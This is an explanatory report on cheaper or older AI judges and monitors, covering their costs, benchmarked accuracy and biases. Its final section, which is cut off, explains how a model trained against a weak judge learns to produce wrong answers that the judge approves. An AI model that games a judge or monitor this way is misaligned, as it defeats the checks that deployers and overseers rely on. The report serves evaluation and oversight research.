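# Weaker AI Evaluators and Unequal Oversight: What Budget-Constrained Deployers Get and Who Bears the Risk

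## What are AI judges and monitors, and why would a deployer choose a weaker one?

An AI evaluator is an AI model that checks the work of another AI system. Companies use evaluators because AI systems now write more text and take more actions than their staff could review. The evaluator is usually a language model of the same general kind as the system it checks, with a prompt that sets out the standard to apply. It also makes mistakes. Evaluators differ widely in ability and price, and when one fails, the organisation that chose it is often not the only party that loses money. This raises the questions of whether organisations with little to spend end up with worse checking and, if they do, who bears the loss.

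A small online shop might use an AI agent to handle its customer-service chat. An agent is a language model that can also act by calling tools, which here are small programs that look up an order, change an address or send a refund. The shop rents the model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and pays by the token, a fragment of text about four characters long. The shop is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use, and the company that built the model is the *provider*. After the agent refunds a few customers for things they never bought, the shop pays for a second model to check each tool call before it runs and block the suspicious ones.

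That second model is a *monitor*, an evaluator that watches a deployed system's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. A *judge* grades finished outputs. The shop might use a judge to check last week's chat transcripts for politeness and accuracy, or to choose between two versions of the agent's instructions. A provider might use a judge's grades as the reward signal when training a new model. The same model can do either job, but a monitor has to decide while a customer waits, and a bad action it misses can lose the shop money immediately, whereas a judge can run overnight and its mistakes spoil a measurement or a training run. Most published testing concerns judges, under the name "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on about 541,000 judgments, and it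 describes such judges as already in use in hundreds of documented commercial systems.

### What "weaker" means

People who write about weak evaluators use "weak" in at least three senses, most commonly to mean small. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with fewer of them costs less to run. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested judges of between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, while the models in Norman and colleagues' study ran from 8 billion to over 100 billion. A deployer who rents a commercial model rarely knows its size. Anthropic's and OpenAI's price lists, for example, give names and prices but not parameter counts.

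"Weaker" can also mean older. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is a weaker judge in this sense than GPT-5.4, from March 2026. But both models cost $2.50 per million input tokens when Norman and colleagues recorded prices in April 2026.

An evaluator can also be weaker because it uses less computation per verdict. The same model can answer in one word or reason for several pages first. Laddha and colleagues ran most of their judges under two limits, 10 tokens and 8,192 tokens. Providers sell this adjustment as a setting. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page, for example, advertises "effort controls" that let a customer trade intelligence against cost task by task. An evaluator of any size is similarly weaker if it sees only part of the record.

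These properties don't always occur together. Claude Haiku 5.5 is small but recent, while Claude Opus 4.1 is old and expensive. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Opus 4.1 at 15 dollars per million input tokens, against 4 dollars for its successor, Opus 5.5. A deployer that chose an older model to save money could pay nearly four times as much per input token.

### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

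Suppose the shop's agent makes 100,000 tool calls in a month and 1,000 of them are harmful, meaning they pay out money the shop does not owe or expose another customer's details. The monitor flags 800 of the harmful calls and 1,980 harmless ones.

A *miss* is a harmful action that the monitor fails to flag, so there are 200 misses. *Recall* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 20%. A *false alarm* is a flag on a harmless action, and the false alarm rate is 1,980 out of 99,000, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are on harmful actions, here 800 out of 2,780, or about 29%.

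Seven in ten flags are wrong, even with a false alarm rate of only 2%, because harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If only 100 calls a month were harmful, the same monitor, with the same recall and false alarm rate, would catch 80 of them and raise 1,998 false alarms, and its precision would drop to about 4%. Precision depends on how common harmful calls are as well as on the monitor, so one firm's figure does not apply to another. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 99% of the calls in the first example.

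For judges, the central error is the *wrong acceptance*, where the judge approves a bad output. Suppose a staff member reads 200 transcripts and finds 160 good and 40 bad. The judge accepts 150 of the good ones and rejects 20 of the bad ones, so it agrees with the staff member on 170 of the 200, or 85%, but it still approves half of the bad transcripts.

*Cohen's kappa* is an attempt to make such agreement figures more honest. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

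kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the human accepts 80% of transcripts and the judge accepts 85%. If each gave verdicts at random at those rates, both would accept 68% of the time (0.80 × 0.85) and both would reject 3% of the time (0.20 × 0.15), so chance agreement is 71%. The observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the transcripts had been bad and the judge had rejected half, chance agreement would have been 50%, and 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

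Norman and colleagues report both raw agreement and kappa for real judges. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers with expert human preferences, a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48, and kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for all 21 judges. Their agreement figures count only the pairs on which the human had a preference, which may account for part of that gap. Either way, a buyer can learn little from a vendor's claim of "85% agreement with humans" without knowing how often the humans said yes.

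Many evaluators return a score instead of a yes or no, and the deployer decides where to draw the line. *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate good items from bad ones, regardless of where that line is. It is the probability that the evaluator scores a random good item above a random bad one, and 0.5 is chance. If a judge scores two good replies 9 and 6 and two bad ones 7 and 2, the good reply scores higher in three of the four good-bad pairs (all but 6 against 7), so AUC is 0.75. For a monitor that scores suspicion, AUC is the share of pairs in which the harmful action scores higher. The deployer's results also depend on where it draws the line. In the judge example, accepting replies scored 5 or above lets one bad reply through, while accepting only those scored 8 or above keeps out both bad replies but rejects one good one.

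"False positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature, depending on whether "positive" means that a judge approves an output or that a monitor flags one. In the first sense it is a wrong acceptance, which lets bad work pass, and in the second it is a false alarm, which causes delay and annoyance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page uses the second meaning when it announces an update to an earlier model's biology safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives", meaning that fewer legitimate questions now set them off. A reader who assumed the first meaning would wrongly conclude that the safeguards had become stricter.

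### The monthly bill

The cost of running a rented evaluator depends on how many checks it makes, how much it reads and how much it writes:

monthly cost = number of checks × (input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens)

Laddha and colleagues give the same formula for a judge that grades a batch of solutions. Suppose the shop's monitor reads the refund policy, the order record, the tool descriptions and the recent conversation at each tool call, a total of 8,000 tokens, or a little over three average web pages. At 100,000 calls a month, that makes 800 million input tokens. At the April 2026 prices listed by Norman and colleagues, reading them cost $120 with the cheapest models ($0.15 per million tokens) and $4,000 with the most expensive ($5 per million).

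The range has since widened at both ends. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list and Anthropic's both list the newest top model at 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens. Both companies also sell a small model for 0.10 and 0.50 dollars. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* page lists Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google describes as its most capable reasoning model, at 4 and 20 dollars from 1 December 2026, after a promotion at half that price. The table below shows the shop's bill at standard list prices from the second half of 2026, assuming each verdict takes 200 output tokens, enough for a short explanation.

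| Evaluator | Provider | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly bill, 8,000 tokens read per call | Monthly bill, 50,000 tokens read per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 / $40 | $7,200 | $40,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 / $40 | $7,200 | $40,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 / $20 | $3,600 | $20,400 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google Cloud | $4 / $20 | $3,600 | $20,400 |
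| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 / $10 | $1,800 | $10,200 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | $1 / $5 | $900 | $5,100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | $0.30 / $2.50 | $290 | $1,550 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 / $0.50 | $90 | $510 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 / $0.50 | $90 | $510 |

The model in the top row costs 80 times as much as the one in the bottom row, although price is a poor guide to how well a model judges. The agent itself costs the shop $3,600 a month if it runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and reads and writes about as much per call as its monitor does. Using Claude Haiku 5.5 as the monitor adds 2.5% to that bill, while using Claude Fable 5.2 triples it. An owner who has not yet had a serious loss therefore has an obvious reason to pick Haiku. The table leaves out the cost of paying people to label transcripts for testing a judge and to read whatever a monitor flags.

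The right-hand column matters because agent sessions grow. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026), a guest article by a software engineer, explains that each step of an agent's work sends the model the instructions, the tool descriptions and the whole conversation so far again. A monitor that rereads the full record at every step also processes the same text repeatedly. In a session of 20 steps that each add 2,500 tokens, the last check reads 50,000 tokens, and the 20 checks together read 525,000, more than ten times the length of the record. Very long records also reduce the small model's price advantage. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so at 120,000 tokens per call the shop would pay about 6,050 dollars a month for Haiku and 96,800 for Fable, making Fable 16 times as expensive instead of 80.

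Norman and colleagues leave output prices off their list on the ground that judges write short verdicts, and Mane cites data from the company Vantage that put input at about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session. Input also makes up most of the shop's bill when verdicts are short, but not when the evaluator reasons at length, because providers charge for reasoning ("thinking") tokens as output. An evaluator that used all of Laddha and colleagues' 8,192-token allowance on every call would cost the shop about 39,200 dollars a month with Fable, more than four-fifths of it for output, and about 490 dollars with Haiku 5.5. A deployer can therefore save money by using less computation per verdict or a smaller model, though long reasoning from a small model still costs far less than a one-word answer from a large one.

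Discounts reduce the cost of judges more than monitors. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of work that can wait, so the discount can apply to a judge grading last week's transcripts but not to a monitor that must decide before the refund goes out. Both can use caching, in which the provider stores a repeated block of text and charges much less to read it again. If 6,000 of the shop's 8,000 tokens are the same policy and tool descriptions every time, and the shop stores them for an hour at a time, the Fable bill falls from 7,200 dollars to about 2,600.

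The shop can also save money by checking less. If only 5,000 of its 100,000 calls are refunds and it checks only those, Fable costs 360 dollars a month, but no monitor would catch the agent sending a customer's address to a stranger. Mane recommends that a reviewer of software changes read the change and its specification but not the session that produced them, since a reviewer that reads everything has "moved the tokens instead of removing them". For refunds, the monitor would see the order record and the proposed payment but not the chat. This would cost less, but the monitor would miss any sign in the chat that the customer had talked the agent into the refund.

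### Reasons other than the bill

A monitor that can block actions delays each one while checking it. Small models are faster, and Anthropic markets Haiku 5.5 for live support and other uses where speed matters most. Anthropic also offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price, which would raise the shop's monthly bill to 14,400 dollars, 160 times the bill with Haiku.

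Privacy concerns can also lead a deployer to choose a weaker monitor. A monitor reads whatever the agent reads, including names, addresses and complaints, so using a second provider means sharing them with a second company. Anthropic by default keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, with an exemption for eligible customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge about 10% more for processing within a chosen region, on the models that offer it. According to Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* page, Google can use free-tier customers' content to improve its products, but not paying customers' content. The free tier includes Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but not Gemini 4 Carbon, so a deployer with no budget gets the smaller model and has to let Google use any customer data the monitor reads.

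Some deployers avoid all this by running an evaluator on their own hardware. Laddha and colleagues cite privacy, since nothing leaves the local network, and the wish to avoid delays and unannounced model changes by providers. The models they tested run on a single graphics processor. Mane, who keeps such a machine on a desk, notes that once it is there, each extra token costs only the electricity. But the machine costs money, and so does the skill to run it. Mane got about ten times as much work out of one setup of the serving software as out of another, with the same model on the same hardware. A desk-sized machine also limits the deployer to a small model. A clinic or law office that hosts its own evaluator this way for confidentiality has therefore accepted a weaker one in the first sense of the word, even if money was not the reason.

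Another reason is inertia. A firm sets up a judge, it seems to work, and nobody looks at it again. Norman and colleagues class GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini among the "widely-deployed production judges" in spring 2026, when both models were close to two years old. This classification is not a count of users, but it fits what one would expect of a component that customers never see. Keeping an older model does not reliably save money. A firm that set up its monitor on Claude Haiku 4.5 and never switched pays 900 dollars a month, while the newer Haiku 5.5 would cost 90.

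Providers sometimes move customers to a newer model without the customers changing anything. TrustList's *Gemini API reroutes 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash calls from 1 December* reports that Google now answers requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and bills them at the newer models' rates. Both retired models are on Norman and colleagues' list of production judges. A deployer that had measured the old evaluator's recall or kappa on its own cases can't apply those figures to the replacement, and would have to label and test again to find out whether the new model is better or worse.

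## Do smaller and older models make less accurate judges?

Older models are less accurate judges when they have to work out for themselves which of two answers is correct. Smaller models are often less accurate too, though the gap ranges from none to large. But almost any judge is good enough for some tasks, and on at least one task even the best judge tested did little better than chance, so a deployer who spends more does not always get better verdicts.

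### Age, size and price

The clearest evidence on age comes from Norman and colleagues, who ran their 21 judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. The hardest is JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, coding, writing and analysis. One answer in each pair is labeled as objectively correct, and the judge has to pick it. The table gives the results for seven of the judges, along with their kappa on MT-Bench, the set of expert preferences.

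| Judge | Released | Input price per million tokens | JudgeBench kappa | JudgeBench wrong picks, ties aside | MT-Bench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $5.00 | 0.875 | 4% | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | 0.606 | 19% | 0.457 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $2.50 | 0.309 | 33% | 0.451 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | $1.00 | 0.653 | 17% | 0.435 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | $0.75 | 0.372 | 30% | 0.376 |
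| GPT-oss 120B | August 2025 | $0.15 | 0.687 | 15% | 0.441 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | 0.325 | 32% | 0.396 |

GPT-4o picks the wrong answer in a third of pairs, and the newer GPT-5.4 does so in under a fifth. Random guessing would be wrong in half. The two models cost the same, so price can't explain the difference. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released between them, has a kappa of 0.487. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B also share a price, the lowest in the study, but GPT-oss 120B, released 13 months later, has twice the kappa.

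The same pattern holds more loosely across all 21 judges. The rank correlation with JudgeBench kappa is about 0.67 for release date and about 0.38 for input price, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Twenty-one models are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, but they suggest that release date is a better guide than price for a deployer choosing a judge.

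GPT-oss 120B's lead over GPT-5.4, at about a seventeenth of the price, may reflect more computation per verdict rather than a better model. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and Norman and colleagues switched this off or cut it short where they could, partly to keep the judges comparable. GPT-5.4 ran with no reasoning, but their settings list no such restriction for GPT-oss 120B, which is built to reason before it answers. GPT-5.4 might score higher than 0.606 in the way most customers would use it.

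Size is harder to isolate because the large providers rarely publish it. One substitute is to compare the large and small models that a company released at about the same time:

- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on the same day, with the large model at five times the price, and their kappas are 0.487 and 0.466.
- GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.603 and its cheaper sibling, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.578.
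- GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.4-mini by 0.606 to 0.372.
- Claude Opus 4.6 beat the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.875 to 0.782.

With 350 items, each of these kappas has a sampling error of very roughly 0.05 or a little less, so the first three gaps may be noise, but the GPT-5.4 gap is not. In the older OpenAI pairs, the small model did no worse than the large one, mostly because the large one was not very good at this task either.

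Some developers publish the sizes of their open models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and is about five months older, but their kappas are nearly the same, at 0.283 and 0.289. Mixtral 8x22B, a still larger model from April 2024, has the lowest kappa of all, 0.271. A firm that uses an old, large open model as its judge is therefore paying for extra hardware without getting extra accuracy, at least on questions like these.

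Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception to all of these rules of thumb. It is the smallest model in Anthropic's range, costs less than half as much as GPT-5.4 and came out five months earlier, yet it scored slightly higher. A model's release date, price and size give some indication of how well it judges, but they can't replace testing it.

### Why MT-Bench shows so little of this

A deployer who looked only at MT-Bench would see almost none of these differences. OpenAI's three flagship models score 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, but 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. Across all 21 judges, scores span 0.604 on JudgeBench and only 0.135 on MT-Bench, from 0.376 to 0.511. Judges with adjacent ranks on MT-Bench are less than 0.01 apart on average, so a judge's rank there means little. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7, from the Chinese company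 MiniMax, ranks seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute this to the type of label. JudgeBench records which answer is correct, while MT-Bench records which answer a person preferred. People's preferences differ, and a more capable judge can't predict a choice on which experts would disagree. Suppose the experts' labels identify the better reply 80% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with the labels on 80% of pairs, and a judge that found the better reply 75% of the time would agree on 65% (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20). The 25-point difference in ability would shrink to 15 points in measured agreement, and noisier labels would shrink it further.

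The noise in human labels can be large enough to leave no room for improvement. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges with people on 200 graded answers to technical-support questions. The people agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.562, and the best judge agreed with them at 0.620. Not every preference test is this noisy. On PandaLM, a set of paired answers to general questions, people agreed at 0.920 and the best judge reached 0.753. Norman and colleagues give no ceiling based on human agreement for MT-Bench, so noisy labels are a likely but unproven explanation there.

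Each pair in RewardBench, the third set in Norman and colleagues' study, has one approved answer and one rejected answer. Kappa ranges from 0.616 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.898 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Weak judges do better here, but Qwen 3 8B still picks the rejected answer in 17% of pairs, about four times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The MT-Bench result is reassuring only for some jobs. If the online shop with the refund agent wants to know which of two greetings customers will prefer, GPT-4o is about as good a judge as its successor. But the same model may be wrong a third of the time about which of two explanations of a tax rule is correct, and the shop could not have predicted this from the model's MT-Bench score.

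### Small models with and without the right answer

Yang and colleagues tested size more directly by comparing Alibaba's Qwen3 models at 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each with the next size up. They also compared four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, each with the next, to represent upgrading to a newer version. For each step, they counted the items that exactly one of the two judges got right and tested whether the split was more lopsided than chance would produce. With 18 such tests, about one would look significant by luck, so they required stronger evidence from each.

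Only two of the 18 results cleared it, and both were for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. One was on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead a judge, where accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. The other was on a sample of about 2,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' replies. On PandaLM, the 32B model scored 77% and the 1.7B model 78%.

Size may still matter above 4 billion parameters despite these results, because the tests compare only models adjacent in size, and two modest gains can each fall short of significance while adding up to a real one. On LLMBar, the 32B model scored 68%, six points above the 4B model. Even at 32B, though, Qwen3 was far less accurate than the best judge in the study, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Zhipu, which scored 90% on the same pairs.

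Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points from one MiniMax release to the next on any of the paired datasets, and none of the nine tests was significant even before the correction. The larger effect of age in Norman and colleagues' data may reflect a longer gap between models. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are 22 months apart, whereas MiniMax put out all four releases within about half a year. MiniMax also aimed its training at agent work, which need not improve judging, and Yang and colleagues used no test like JudgeBench, where the effect of age was largest. A firm probably loses little accuracy by using a judge that is one release behind, but it may lose a lot if the judge is two years behind.

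Laddha and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about small judges. Their best judge, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, was correct 89.55% of the time, compared with 88.22% for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and 87.81% for Qwen3-4B. Even Qwen3-1.7B reached about 86% when it could reason first. On this evidence, a clinic or law office that hosts its own judge for confidentiality loses very little accuracy.

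However, the judges in that experiment were given the correct answers. Two student models solved problems from eight standard question sets in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge then received the question, the student's solution and the reference answer, and had to mark the solution correct or incorrect. This task is mostly comparison, so a judge can mark a sum wrong by noticing that 42 is not 44, without knowing how to do the sum. Laddha and colleagues describe judging without a reference as "a distinct, harder task" and leave it for later work.

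Several Qwen3 models appear in more than one of these studies, so comparing their scores gives a rough idea of how much the reference answer helps. Random guessing would score 50% in the table's middle column.

| Judge | Choosing between two answers | Marking against the reference answer, one-word verdict (Laddha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46% on LLMBar (Yang and colleagues) | 84% |
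| Qwen3-4B | 62% on LLMBar (Yang and colleagues) | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% on JudgeBench (Norman and colleagues) | 89% |

The presence of a reference answer does not explain the whole difference, because the questions also differ, and LLMBar and JudgeBench are hard by design. But a reader who saw only the right-hand column would form a very different opinion of an 8B judge.

The right-hand column also makes all three models look like better judges than they are. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems and one of the eight sets, one student solved 95% of the problems and the other 82%, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored about 89%. Laddha and colleagues' main results give accuracy but not how often a judge accepts a wrong answer, which is what a deployer would want to know. Even on accuracy, the 1.74-point gap between Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 means that the smaller model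 makes about a sixth more mistakes.

Some models are also too small to judge reliably, even with the reference answer supplied. Llama 3.2 1B was correct only 43% of the time when it had to answer in one word and 66% when it could reason. Subject matters as much as size. With one-word verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 96% on mathematics and 59% on general reasoning, a gap that Laddha and colleagues tentatively attribute to training heavy in mathematics. A firm that tested the model on invoices and then used it on complaints could find it much less accurate than expected.

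The third sense of "weaker", less computation per verdict, has no consistent effect in this study. Of the 13 judges that ran under both limits, eight did better on mathematics when they answered immediately, and eight did better on general reasoning when they reasoned first. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. When the judge only has to match a number, long reasoning seems to give it more chances to change a right verdict to a wrong one.

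Weaker judges also depend more on how the deployer words the instructions. Laddha and colleagues gave five of their judges six different role descriptions. One that called for leniency, with partial credit and forgiveness for errors, cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 87% to 77% but changed Qwen3-14B's by only about a tenth of a point. A call for strictness similarly reduced the accuracy of Phi-4-mini when it reasoned at length, apparently by making it less likely to accept correct answers. A small firm that uses a weaker judge with its own untested prompt therefore risks a loss of accuracy that a buyer of a stronger judge mostly avoids.

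### Scoring without a right answer

The ranking of the small judges changed when Laddha and colleagues had them score open-ended work from 1 to 5. On 80 MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4 fell from first place to ninth, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with those of two much larger models used as the standard. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 that always reasons before answering, came first with a correlation of 0.57.

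The first test used only eighty conversations, and its standard was a pair of AI models. It therefore partly measured whether a small judge resembles a large one, and a model that reasons at length may resemble a large one for reasons unrelated to quality. The second test used human scores for 1,600 summaries of news articles, and Phi-4 again came first, with a correlation of 0.52. The judges that had been best at marking were usually the best at scoring these summaries. The judges' scores correlated better with people's ratings of coherence than with their ratings of fluency, for which the top judges' correlations were only 0.36 to 0.42.

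A correlation of 0.5 leaves a lot of disagreement about individual items. A shop could average such scores over thousands of transcripts to learn whether this month's agent is better than last month's, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction, but it could not use them to decide which employee's chat deserves a complaint.

### Order, length and a judge's own work

Judges' errors often run in a consistent direction. One example is *position bias*, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing each MT-Bench pair in both orders. A judge that ignored order would give each position half of the wins, and the bias is how far a position's share is from half. It was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so one position won 69% of the time, and 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

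Small and cheap judges were generally worse, with some exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest bias (0.125), while the larger model in its family had the lowest. But GPT-5.4-mini (0.013) was far less biased than GPT-5.4 (0.083), and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were equally biased. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 for about an eighth of the price. DeepSeek V3.2, which ranks third on MT-Bench, had a bias of 0.094.

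Some of these low figures are misleading because flips in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither position overall, yet it changed its verdict on 14% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini did so on 38% of pairs and Qwen 3 8B on 37%, compared with about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a judge picks a different answer in each order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so flips could account for up to 19 of GPT-4o-mini's 32 wrong picks per hundred. This suggests that it often has no consistent preference between the answers.

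Running the judge again on the same pair in the same order doesn't reveal any of this. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (0.992, where 1 is complete agreement), but it was the most biased judge in the study. Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a judge test it in both orders as well as repeatedly. Using both orders doubles the cost of the test, which matters less when the judge is cheap.

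Yang and colleagues also found that weaker judges tended to show more position bias on LLMBar. Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32% of pairs when the order changed, while the four MiniMax models did so on 12% to 15%. Among the MiniMax models, the newest changed its verdict most often. Across all eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957, but eight judges on one dataset aren't enough to establish a general law.

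The two studies disagree about *verbosity bias*, a preference for longer answers whatever their quality. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. Yang and colleagues added a fixed piece of harmless padding and measured how judges responded. The bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

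The smallest judge in Norman and colleagues' study has 8 billion parameters, so the study didn't test anything as weak as Qwen3-1.7B. The methods also measure different things. A correlation over natural pairs can be close to zero even if padding would sway the judge in particular cases. It isn't clear that a fair judge should have a correlation of zero, since some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user asked for. Norman and colleagues warn against reading their result as proof that the problem has gone away, and a deployer with a very small judge has good reason to heed them.

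*Self-preference* is the tendency of a model to rate its own output too highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own text. Norman and colleagues cite this finding but did not measure self-preference in their own cohort. Stronger models still show the bias. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. The shop would have this problem if it used the same model to write replies and to grade them against those of its staff. Buying a stronger judge from the same family would not obviously help, and neither Norman and colleagues nor Hong shows whether self-preference is worse in weak judges.

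### When the best judges fail too

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a task on which spending more barely buys a better judge, unlike in the examples so far. Baig and colleagues wanted to know whether AI models could help choose which AI safety research to pursue. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

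Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the resulting labels about 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Every other model fell within the range that random guessing on 92 pairs would produce about 95% of the time, which is roughly 40% to 60%. Those models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best judges on JudgeBench.

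Newer models did not reliably score better. Fable 5 is newer than Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but so are Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither of their scores was distinguishable from chance.

With more computation, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only one of five models that gained from extra effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same research question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one stuck to the question, despite instructions not to.

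A low score on TASTE is weaker evidence of bad judgment than a low score on JudgeBench, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. The labels record the researchers' tastes, and before the discussions and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable used few tokens and could not search the web. The paper's timetable supports the ten-minute figure. The test may therefore measure quick impressions more than the conclusions a person or model could reach after a day's work. Most deployers use judges for quick impressions, though, so the result is still relevant to them.

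### Which jobs punish a weak judge

A weak judge would be a sensible choice for some of the shop's judging tasks. Checking that the refund in a transcript matches the amount in the order record only requires comparing two figures. A 4B model on the shop's own machine would probably do this nearly as well as any model the shop could rent, and it might do better giving a one-word verdict than writing a page of reasoning. A cheap judge can also safely choose the friendlier of two greetings, as long as the shop shows it the greetings in both orders.

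Replies that sound helpful but ignore what the customer asked are riskier, since they resemble the pairs in LLMBar. On that benchmark, the smallest judge did no better than chance, and a 32B model was still wrong in nearly a third of cases. A weak judge does worst when it has to find the right answer itself, such as whether two discounts can be combined under a policy full of exceptions. The 2024 models and the small open ones got about a third of such questions wrong on JudgeBench, compared with about one in 23 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the shop can write down the correct answers in advance, the judge only has to compare replies with them, which is the easy task.

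The owner should not expect much from a judge at any price on a question such as which of two new returns policies would be better for the business. TASTE concerned research proposals, not shops, but in both cases nobody can look up the answer, and experienced people disagree.

Even the safe jobs are safe only while nothing pushes the agent towards whatever the judge scores highly. The judges in these studies graded answers that nobody had tuned to raise their scores, and errors grow when answers are tuned that way.

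## Are weaker judges easier to exploit?

Weaker judges are usually easier to exploit. When a system learns from a judge's verdicts, or someone uses them to select its outputs, the judge approves more and more bad work. In most experiments, this happens faster and goes further with a weaker judge. But judges of the same size can differ widely in how easy they are to exploit, and researchers disagree about whether the damage depends on the judge's own quality or on how it compares with the system it checks.

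A judge's *exploitability* is how much its error rate rises when someone optimises a system to score well with that judge. A benchmark score can't measure this, because the answers the judge grades are fixed in advance.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

A provider that uses a judge as the reward signal repeats a short loop many times:

1. The model in training, which researchers call the *policy*, writes several answers to the same question, often eight or sixteen.
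2. The judge scores each answer, usually without seeing a correct one.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It adjusts the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The adjusted policy answers the next questions, and the loop starts again.

This loop rewards an answer that scores well because the judge made a mistake just as it rewards one that scores well because it is right. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one kind of bad answer, and the policy writes that kind 1% of the time. On a benchmark of the policy's answers, the flaw lowers the judge's measured accuracy by one percentage point. In training, every such answer earns full reward, so the policy writes more of them, and if they are easier to produce than correct answers, they can come to make up most of its output. The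 same judge would then be wrong about most of the answers it grades.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the judge's approval rate as a sum of two parts:

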